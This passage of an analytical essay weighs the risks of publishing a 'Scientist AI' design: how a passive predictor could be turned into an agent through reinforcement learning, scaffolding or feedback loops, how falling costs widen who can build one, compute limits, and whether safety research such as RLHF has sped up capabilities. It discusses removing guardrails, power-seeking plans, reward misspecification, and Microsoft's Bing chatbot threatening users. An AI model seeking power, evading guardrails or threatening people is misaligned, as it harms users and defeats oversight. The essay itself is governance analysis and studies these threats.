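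But the tasks were short and the environments simple. An agent that can find a clean plate in a text game is far less capable than one that can break into a company. Developers have since relied heavily on further training to build more capable agents. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented example of how much such training can add.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model it had already trained to predict text. In the simplest version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the model problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's average score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The full R1 model, which went through several further stages of training, scored about 80%,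 roughly the same as OpenAI's o1.

DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that the computation for this additional training cost about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of the $5.6 million or so it had reported for training the underlying V3 model. Both figures are estimates based on the price of renting the chips for the final training runs. They leave out salaries, failed experiments and earlier research, so they understate what a newcomer would have to spend.

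DeepSeek also tried the same kind of reinforcement learning on a smaller model, made by Alibaba, with 32 billion weights. The model scored 47% on the mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained it to copy answers from R1, it scored about 73%. So reinforcement learning achieved much less with a weaker predictor, and copying an existing strong system worked better than repeating the method that produced it.

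DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek had to work out its own training method, but it had already been using reinforcement learning for mathematics before o1-preview appeared. A skilled, well-prepared company therefore needed about four months to catch up, and a group starting from nothing would probably have needed longer.

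R1 is only a partial example of turning a predictor into an agent. DeepSeek built it to answer questions and didn't train it to pursue long tasks with tools. But the training did reward the model for reaching a particular result, which is a step towards goal-directedness as Bengio and colleagues define it. If adding a goal to a Scientist AI cost a similar fraction of the original training, almost all of the cost of building a dangerous agent would come from building the predictor.

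That would make stolen weights far more dangerous than a published design. If a Scientist AI were as expensive as DeepSeek's model, someone with its weights might need only about the $294,000 that DeepSeek spent, while someone with just the design would also need the $5.6 million and would have to make the method work.

### Why a Scientist AI might be harder to convert

Language models learn from text by people who have goals, make plans and describe what they did next. ReAct takes advantage of this, because a model continuing a record of somebody completing a task will write the next sensible action. The Scientist AI is meant to avoid this kind of imitation. It would be trained to treat a statement such as "I'm going to search the kitchen" as evidence about the person who made it, and a few worked examples shouldn't lead the Predictor to continue writing as that person.

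The Predictor also assigns probabilities to statements, whereas a language model writes text. The Predictor can rate a proposed action, but something else has to propose it. The Explainer would be of some use because it suggests statements that may help answer a question, but it is meant to explain data, not invent plans.

Neither difference looks like a lasting obstacle. The Predictor still has to model what people say, since its data are mostly records of their statements. A builder could ask it which action an experienced engineer would probably recommend, and so indirectly imitate the engineer. It would be simpler to have an ordinary language model propose actions and the Predictor rate them. LawZero's guardrail for existing agents would combine the two kinds of system in much the same way.

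The list of candidates, which looked like a possible weak point in the bank fraud example, is probably not a serious problem for familiar tasks, because language models are now good enough at proposing steps. It could be a serious problem for unfamiliar tasks. If nobody has written about a particular way to disable a power grid, a language model may not suggest it, and the Predictor can't rate a plan it never receives.

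Reinforcement learning might also work differently on a Scientist AI. A network that has learned to judge claims accurately could be an excellent starting point for an agent, or it could need a lot of retraining before it produced useful actions. Rewarding it for results would break the rule that training must ignore the consequences of its answers, and might damage the accuracy that made it worth using. Nobody can measure any of this yet because no full-scale Scientist AI exists. LawZero could get an early indication by trying to convert its small models into agents, although publishing the results would show others how well the conversion works.

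### Feedback loops and requested plans

Someone with a good predictor could connect it to code that acts, observes the result and queries the predictor again. Or they could use the predictor to find a complete plan and carry it out themselves. Commenters in a forum discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues disagreed about how dangerous these two uses are.

One commenter thought that the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as somebody treats its classifications as moves, with no change to the program itself. The commenter also thought that developers could easily create an agent by accident whenever an oracle's answers affect the world in a consistent way, even without a feedback loop.

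A defender of the general approach replied that the training signal strongly affects whether a system becomes an agent. At one extreme, developers could use a company's share price as the signal and let the system take many actions a second over several years. If it became competent, it would almost certainly be a powerful agent. Reinforcement learning on language models is much less extreme, because the tasks are shorter and less closely connected to the outside world. At the other extreme, developers score only the system's outputs and never their effects, which is much less likely to produce an agent.

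Another commenter pointed out a possible flaw in this comparison. If passive training is a less efficient way to reach a given ability, such as curing cancer, developers will need more computation, and the extra computation might make the system more agentic. The commenter suspected that finding out which effect is larger might take experiments.

The defender accepted that people could get more agency out of an oracle by connecting it to a feedback loop or asking it for plans. A feedback loop could "in principle easily produce dangerous agency", just as reinforcement learning on long tasks could. Plans seemed much less worrying to the defender. A powerful agent is trained to produce outputs that bring about certain results, and it will change them if people try to prevent those results, whereas an oracle gives its best estimate of the truth however people intend to respond. The other participant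 thought it plausible but not certain that plans were less dangerous.

Some people think that the plans themselves are dangerous. In the dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a speaker named John argues that most of the enormous number of possible plans don't work, and that most of those that do involve something that seeks power, because power is useful for almost everything. For him, the hard part is finding a plan to cure cancer that isn't also hostile to human values. The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives a related example, in which someone asks how to cure cancer and gets a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it.

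John's argument applies to an honest Predictor too. The Predictor wouldn't favour harmful plans, but a search for the plan with the highest chance of success would select a harmful one if it worked best. The guardrail could reject many such plans. Without the guardrail, whoever received the plan would have to notice the danger.

Feedback still seems more dangerous than a fixed plan for most long tasks, because fixed plans fail easily. If each step has a 90% chance of going as expected, a six-step plan has a 53% chance of going as expected throughout, and a thirty-step plan has a 4% chance. An agent that observes each result can change its plan when a bank employee asks an unexpected question. A person following a written plan could also adapt by asking the predictor for new advice, but would be slower than code and may decide to stop. The most dangerous written plans are probably instructions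 for building a system that can adapt by itself.

A developer can avoid both dangers by refusing to add feedback loops or act on risky plans, but this doesn't stop anyone else from doing so. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Ediz Ucar responded to the claim that developers who avoid reinforcement learning and similar methods probably won't get agents for a long time. Ucar argued that some simple scaffolding could make a perfect oracle highly agentic, and that somebody would add it even if the oracle's developers did not. The AI researcher David Krueger, a former student of Bengio's, didn't disagree. He wrote that the careful developers would not have agents for a long time, but "someone else does though". That person would still need a copy of the oracle, or the money and skill to build one from its description.

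## Who could build from a published design as costs fall

Few organisations today have the money and skill to build a leading AI from a description of it. But training an AI to any given standard gets cheaper every year, and nobody can withdraw a design once readers have copied it. A design published in 2026 will therefore still be available in 2030 or 2035 to anyone who can afford to follow it by then.

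Newer models soon overtake released weights, but a published design becomes cheaper to follow as chips and training methods improve, and these improvements may also lead to a better result. The design will become obsolete when researchers eventually find something better. The danger is greatest if costs fall a long way before then.

### What a builder needs besides the design

Someone building from a design needs computation, data, skilled staff and the money to pay for them. The computation needed for a given task is getting cheaper because chips perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines these two trends into one measure. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations per dollar on AI chips doubled about every two years. Training a program to recognise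 images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Data is becoming more expensive for the leading companies. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs. Latecomers can avoid much of this expense by training on the output of an existing model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model it copied and took 3% as much computation to train. But nobody has built a full-scale Scientist AI, so the first people to follow its design would have nothing to copy. They would also have to turn ordinary text into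 attributed records, probably with help from existing language models.

Skilled staff are still scarce, and Pilz and colleagues note that a large computing budget doesn't guarantee a powerful model without them. But AI systems now do a growing share of the engineering. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written over 80% of the code it merged in May. The length of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, judged by how long the tasks take skilled people, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to the METR measurements used in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). A small team can rent such systems or download slightly weaker ones, so it needs fewer engineers than it would have a few years ago, though it still needs people who can tell why a training run has failed.

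### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe how falling costs affect different builders with a simple formula,

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money invested in computation, f_h converts the money into a number of operations, and f_a converts the operations into p, the performance of the trained system. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement has an access effect, which is that a given level of performance costs less and more builders can reach it. It also has a performance effect, which is that a given budget buys more performance.

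Suppose nobody can yet train an AI that breaks into well-defended computers by itself. As efficiency improves, a company with an enormous budget is the first to train one. Later a smaller company can afford to, and eventually an individual can. By then the first company has moved on to something more powerful. The leaders can therefore stay ahead indefinitely, even though everybody eventually gets each capability.

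This simple version assumes that all builders benefit equally from each improvement and never change their budgets. Pilz and colleagues point out that the leading companies keep some improvements to themselves and have increased their spending much faster than anybody else, so their lead can grow. Publishing a training method partly counteracts this. If LawZero discovered a more efficient method and kept it secret, only its own f_a would improve, and it can't afford to use the method at the largest scale. Publishing the method would improve f_a for everybody who could apply it, so the leaders could build better predictors and smaller builders could reach today's standards sooner.

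The leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget can no longer improve them much. Predictors have ceilings too, because no amount of computation will forecast a fair coin toss. If the questions that matter for planning an attack have low ceilings, a latecomer's predictor would eventually be about as useful as the best one.

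### How fast the cost falls

Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithms are improving. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), is that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the central estimate, the computation needed falls by a factor of close to three each year.

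More recent estimates are often higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the saving in computation at about sixfold a year, with a range from one (no improvement) to 50. The Epoch AI newsletter on drivers of progress gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less computation than any earlier model. The median saving across levels was sixteenfold a year. Giving more weight to the levels the researcher trusted most raised the estimate to about sixtyfold.

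Suppose that a system costs $100 million to train today and that only algorithms improve. If the saving is r-fold each year, the cost reaches $1 million after

log(100) / log(r)

years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Saving per year | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Training and running models, pooled from four sources | 2.5x | 5.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training, 2012 to 2023 | About 3x | 4.2 |
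| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a given level of capability | About 6x | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | All training, one author's guess | About 10x | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16x | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60x | 1.1 |

Large companies and governments can spend $100 million on a single training run, while many thousands of businesses, universities and rich individuals could spend $1 million. By these estimates, the number of possible builders could grow greatly within one to five years, or hardly at all if the bottom of Epoch AI's range is right.

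Cheaper chips would shorten these times. If the price of an operation also halves every two years, a threefold yearly saving from algorithms becomes about 4.2-fold overall, and the cost reaches $1 million in 3.2 years. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a similar estimate, that the cost of training to a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years.

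The sources disagree partly because Ho and colleagues studied only the first stage of training, whereas the MIRI post includes the later ones. The evidence is also poor, because companies often don't disclose how much computation they used and many of the trend lines are based on only a few models. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

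The MIRI figures are the most relevant in one respect, because most people building from a published design would be catching up with somebody else. But they probably overstate how fast the cost of a Scientist AI would fall. Some of the recent savings may come from training small models on the output of larger ones, which nobody can do until a large Scientist AI exists. Developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which makes a cheap model look closer to an expensive one than it is. A three- to tenfold fall in cost each year seems more reasonable for somebody starting from the design alone, though this is only a guess.

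The cost of running a finished system also matters because an agent may have to query its predictor thousands of times. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, after adjusting for cheaper chips. An attack that costs too much to run today may be affordable in a few years, even if the attacker never trains anything.

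### Starting from somebody else's weights

All these calculations are for a builder who trains a system from scratch. Downloading an open-weight model is cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. That gap is about the size of the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

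How far open models lag behind the best models depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the lag was six to seven months for cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the best open model. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private tests. If that applies to Epoch AI's general index, the true lag could be nearer eight months. Even so, somebody with no money for training can have a model in 2027 that roughly matches the best of 2026.

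Anyone who wants a good predictor can already download an open-weight model, which in one way weakens the argument against publishing a passive design. The design would add only the abilities that a Scientist AI has and open-weight models lack. If Bengio is right that a Scientist AI would predict better, the design could add a lot.

Anyone with the published method could also use the design sooner by continuing to train the latest open-weight model, as LawZero plans to do in some of its own experiments. This would lose the mathematical guarantee, but that would matter little to someone who intended to remove the guardrail. If further training gives most of the benefit, a system that would cost $100 million to build from scratch might cost a small group a few million dollars or less as soon as LawZero publishes the method, without the wait of several years shown in the table. LawZero hasn't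 yet shown that this works, and its results will be important evidence of how dangerous it would be to publish the method.

### What the leaders' head start is worth

The builders who reach a dangerous capability first have some time to prepare before others reach it. Pilz and colleagues suggest using that time to test models for dangerous abilities, warn governments and build defences. For example, the first builders could find and repair flaws in widely used programs before weaker models can exploit them. They also have more computers, so they can run many more copies of a model than an attacker can. That advantage may last even after the attacker's model is as good as theirs.

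The value of a four-to-eight-month head start depends on the kind of attack. That is long enough to repair many software flaws, although some hospitals and factories run old equipment that they can't update quickly. Passing most laws or replacing a country's power-grid controls would take far longer. In biology, a better model may not help much. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable predictor of protein structures may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

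If the leading developers can't control their best models, they might not dare to use them for defence, and if they slow down to make the models safer, everybody else catches up. A reliable passive AI would be especially useful in this situation, because defenders could trust its answers. That is a reason to give the companies that maintain important software access to a finished predictor before anybody publishes how to train one.

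Publishing the method first would leave the leaders with only the head start that comes from having more money. That head start might still last several years for a system that costs $100 million to train. But one company could end it much sooner by releasing the weights, and Pilz and colleagues stress that such a release is immediate and irreversible.

### Why small builders may gain less

The most capable systems are getting more expensive even as any given capability gets cheaper. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the leaders' effective computation (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows 15-fold a year, while that of a builder with a fixed amount of computation grows only threefold.

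If an AI is dangerous only when it is better than the defenders' AI, small builders are becoming less of a threat. If an AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a pathogen, small builders will eventually reach that level, however far ahead the leaders are. Both kinds of danger probably exist.

Bengio expects a full-scale Scientist AI to cost billions. A $2 billion price would fall to $1 million in 6.9 years if it dropped threefold each year, 4.2 years if it dropped sixfold and 2.7 years if it dropped sixteenfold. Governments would have more time than in the $100 million example, but still less than a decade.

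A stronger reason for doubt is that many improvements may work well only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without several well-known improvements and measured how much computation each one saved. Together, these reduced computation by less than a factor of ten. They estimated from other publications that the improvements they hadn't tested saved less than another factor of ten, so small models had become less than 100 times more efficient.

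Gundlach and colleagues then compared the LSTM, which was popular for language until about 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it, at different sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. The Epoch AI newsletter reports that in this work the advantage was about sixfold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. When they extended the trend to the largest models of 2023, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data explained most of the progress they could account for. They conclude that better algorithms have helped builders with a lot of computation more than those with little.

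The cost of copying a current system may fall more slowly than past estimates suggest. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers saved money, but developers could do it only once. A system that costs $100 million today already uses a Transformer, so anyone copying it has to wait for a new discovery to make a similar saving.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, but the conclusions extend to models trained with about 100,000 times as much computation. The experiments also mostly leave out better data and later stages of training. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, capabilities have improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, and better data explains this more easily than scale does.

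Nobody knows whether the Scientist AI's training method would work better at large scale. If it does, publishing it would mainly help the leading companies. If it saves the same proportion of computation at every size, small builders would benefit just as much. LawZero could get some idea of which is true by comparing its small models with ordinary ones at several sizes before deciding whether to publish the method.

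### Limits on computation

Governments could also limit what people can build, regardless of what has been published, by controlling access to chips. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI systems. Law and security features built into the chips would enforce the caps. Aguirre considers this feasible because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. The caps are meant to prevent AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, while still allowing powerful tools that people control. A passive AI could be one of those tools, so the caps would help stop its users from turning it into something more dangerous.

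In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more concerned with terrorists and small hostile states. They compare AI chips to uranium and want governments to track the most powerful ones, stop smuggling, and require chips to report their location. They also want much better protection for the weights of advanced models, since chip controls do little against someone who has stolen a finished system. Pilz and colleagues add that companies renting out computers could check who their customers are and watch for suspicious activity.

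In a November 2026 interview, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said it was urgent to stop the advance towards ever more capable systems that nobody is sure how to control, especially the computation used to train the next generation. He said that most AI computation goes into training future systems when it could be putting existing ones to good use. He didn't propose a specific limit, but thought people should discuss how to slow down. He also warned that models can leak and that "The methods can be copied", which is a reason to control something physical as well.

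Critics object that a sufficiently efficient published algorithm would defeat such limits. If somebody found a way to train a dangerous AI on a few ordinary computers, no government could watch every computer capable of it. Some of them also want governments to restrict the publication of advanced AI research. Kembery makes the more moderate objection that small but dangerous models could escape many rules, including part of the EU's AI Act, because those rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation.

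The earlier arithmetic shows how quickly a fixed limit on computation could fail. If a dangerous system needs 100 times more computation than the law allows, and algorithms improve threefold a year, a builder could make the system within the limit after 4.2 years. If they improve sixteenfold a year, it would take 1.7 years. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each cut would restrict more harmless work. After ten years of threefold annual improvements, a limit of 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^20. That is close to what Google DeepMind used to train AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

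Limits on computation can't last forever by themselves, but they could still be very useful for a few years. A single discovery that made dangerous AI possible on ordinary computers would be unlike most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Limits on running AI might also last longer than limits on training it, because someone who trains a dangerous agent cheaply still needs many chips to run thousands of copies, at least until running costs fall too.

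Publishing an efficient design would shorten the time that a limit on training computation works. If the Scientist AI's method needed a tenth of the computation of ordinary training, a fixed limit would fail about 2.1 years earlier, assuming the computation needed falls threefold each year. LawZero therefore has a reason to see whether governments adopt limits before it publishes its most efficient methods, since it can publish later but can't withdraw a method once it is public.

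## Whether published safety research has made AI more capable

Nobody has yet built a full-scale Scientist AI, so none has been misused. But researchers have published other methods for making AI safer, and companies have used some of them to build better products. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

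Somebody would probably have discovered most of these methods eventually, so publishing them mainly makes capabilities arrive sooner. If a paper brings a capability forward by a month, that month is its counterfactual contribution. Publishing a method can also have much less effect than inventing it, because the inventors can use it without telling anyone.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI on goals that are hard to write down, such as cleaning a table. If programmers reward a robot for a rough approximation of a clean table, it may learn to satisfy the approximation and leave the table dirty. The researchers connected this problem to the wider concern that AI systems might pursue the wrong objectives. They also said that solving it would greatly expand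 what reinforcement learning could do, so the work was aimed at both safety and capability from the start.

In their method, a person watches two video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices:

P(the person prefers clip 1) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores. If the scores are 2 and 1, for example, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is about 73%. The agent then learns to behave in ways that score highly, while people continue to compare new clips. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is a hard thing to define in code.

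*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked answers from the models. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples, then trained a reward model on the rankings, and finally trained GPT-3 to score highly on the reward model. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

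The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. For the largest model, the final stage of training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3 itself, though OpenAI also had to pay the contractors.

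It isn't obvious that InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3. RLHF lowered its scores on some standard tests of reading and translation, and OpenAI removed most of the loss by mixing some of the original training back in. RLHF mainly made GPT-3's existing abilities much easier to use, including for harm, since InstructGPT usually did what its users wanted. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

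OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT for conversation and released it in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

### How much sooner ChatGPT arrived

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in a 2023 forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had wanted to work on harder problems, such as supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge for themselves, and thought researchers needed to get a basic method working first. His wild guess was that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some on early language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

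The most detailed criticism came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He thought that RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found the figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was comparing it with a total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made it an increase of 2% to 5%.

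Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about the size of the effect. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building general AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano attributed much less to RLHF because he thought OpenAI could have had nearly the same success by training a model to imitate good conversations.

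Two OpenAI models offer an imperfect test of this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF model was only modestly better, but the two models may also have learned from different data, and average quality may not be what matters most to a company. Habryka thought the main advantage of RLHF was that it stopped chatbots from saying embarrassing things. He pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023 and which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Christiano replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, citing as evidence that it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Neither knew exactly how Microsoft had trained it.

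Somebody would probably have developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) within a few years anyway. Other researchers had been training AI on human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues said their contribution was to scale up this approach to more complex behaviour. Habryka answered that apart from Anthropic, whose founders had come from OpenAI, no leading laboratory had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. That is some evidence that the other laboratories would have taken a while to develop it.

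Another critic argued that Christiano's work had either made no difference, if RLHF was inevitable, or done harm, if it wasn't. Christiano answered that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit. This is a good answer, but it applies to the harm as well, since an inevitable method can still do damage by arriving early. Christiano also conceded that being early had helped less than he had hoped. The more advanced safety methods he wanted to build on RLHF needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited.

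None of these estimates measures the effect of publication. OpenAI invented much of the method and built ChatGPT itself, so it could have done both without publishing any papers. Publication mainly helped other companies follow. In July 2023, for example, Meta released Llama 2, a family of open-weight models that it had trained with RLHF on more than a million human comparisons. Meta had enough money and skill to work out the method from ChatGPT's success, but OpenAI's papers must have saved it some time.

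### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability researchers study how a neural network produces its answers. Their work could reveal a network's hidden goals, but it could also show engineers how to build a better network. AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan opened a debate about this in early 2023 with *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*.

Hobbhahn and Chan argued that safety research could make AI more capable by leading directly to a better design, suggesting an idea to somebody else, or helping engineers find faults faster. They thought most findings would have little effect but a few might have a very large one, so a good record with minor papers wouldn't prove that a major paper was safe. They favoured publishing most work widely and showing the riskiest findings to a few trusted people first.

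One commenter replied that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so publication helps interpretability proportionally more. Another thought that interpretability had been harmless only because it wasn't yet any good. This commenter argued that anyone who understood a network well enough to align it would also know how to improve it, because "it's all one tech tree", much as the same physics leads to both nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs.

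The debate already had a real example from 2022, when researchers at Anthropic described induction heads. These are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. If a story has mentioned "Inspector Okafor", an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely the next time "Inspector" appears.

Later that year, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere used this finding in designing H3, an architecture for language models. Most language models compare every word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. H3 replaces most of these comparisons with a method that takes little more than twice the work when the text doubles in length. Earlier models of this kind were bad at recalling what had followed a particular word, and the researchers used small tests based on induction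 heads to find and fix this weakness. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* points out that the designers of both H3 and a successor, Hyena, credited interpretability research.

The post predicted that neither architecture would speed up AI much. Chan agreed in a comment and said that, as far as he knew, no improvement inspired by interpretability had lasted as models got larger. His reply now looks overstated. Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, developed Mamba, which builds on H3, with Albert Gu in 2023. Companies including Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with ordinary transformer layers. In 2025, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion weights and an architecture descended from Hyena.

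Anthropic's paper probably contributed only a little. Researchers had been developing this family of architectures since before anyone described induction heads, and they already had other tests of recall. Without the paper, they would most likely have found the same weakness somewhat later.

Research on attention sinks has had a clearer effect on leading models. Language models often direct attention they don't need at the first word of a text, and researchers described this pattern, called an attention sink, in 2023 while trying to make models handle very long texts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, include a small change that lets them attend to nothing instead. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford University's website, cites attention sinks as part of a line of research that has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". So understanding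 a network can help people improve it. But the researchers who described attention sinks were trying to make models more efficient, so their success is weak evidence of how often safety research has the same effect.

### Constitutional AI

In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method for making a chatbot harmless without asking people to label thousands of disturbing answers. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, an AI compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic uses these choices to train a reward model, just as RLHF uses human choices. Anthropic still used human ratings to teach the model to be helpful.

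The principles used in the second stage don't have to be about harm. In 2023, researchers at Google used AI feedback to train a model to summarise text. People preferred its summaries to those of a model trained only on examples 71% of the time. For a model trained on human feedback, the figure was 73%. AI feedback was almost as good as human feedback for this ordinary commercial task, and much cheaper.

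In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had used what it called "the constitutional AI approach" to train DeepSeek-V3, with the model voting on the quality of its own answers. DeepSeek said this significantly improved the model's results on subjective tests. This is a well-documented case of a company using a competitor's published safety method to improve its own AI.

DeepSeek and Google would probably have used AI feedback before long even without Anthropic's paper. Human ratings are slow and expensive, and once a model can judge answers well, using it instead is an obvious way to save money. Christiano recalled that his team at OpenAI had discussed replacing human ratings with a model's predictions of them. Anthropic's paper may have brought the method forward by months, but it is unlikely to have done so by many years.

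### What safety benchmarks measure

These cases are well known because the methods succeeded, so they can't show how often safety research improves capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) addresses the broader but different question of whether the tests researchers use to measure safety mostly measure general ability.

The researchers gave a set of AI models a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined each model's results into one capability score. They used the combination that best separated the models, which captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, where a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse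 of the other.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers like those people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 29% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
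| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the ordinary tests had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests mostly track general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher score on TruthfulQA and claim progress on safety. The researchers call this "safetywashing".

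These correlations don't show that publishing safety research speeds up AI. If a company trains a larger model and its scores on both TruthfulQA and mathematics go up, the extra computation caused both improvements, and safety research need not have contributed to either. Measuring the effect of publication would require estimating what AI developers would have done without particular papers, which Ren and colleagues did not attempt.

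A low correlation doesn't show that research is safe to publish either. Larger models weren't better at resisting jailbreaks, but a researcher who found a way to make models resist them might still discover something that improved the models' other abilities.

The study does give reason to be suspicious of some safety research. If scores on a safety test rise whenever models become more capable, researchers trying to raise those scores may end up looking for ways to make models more capable. They would publish the results as safety research, and others could use them for any purpose.

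One finding is especially relevant to a passive AI because it concerns the accuracy of probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly says 0% or 100% each day, but the second is far more useful.

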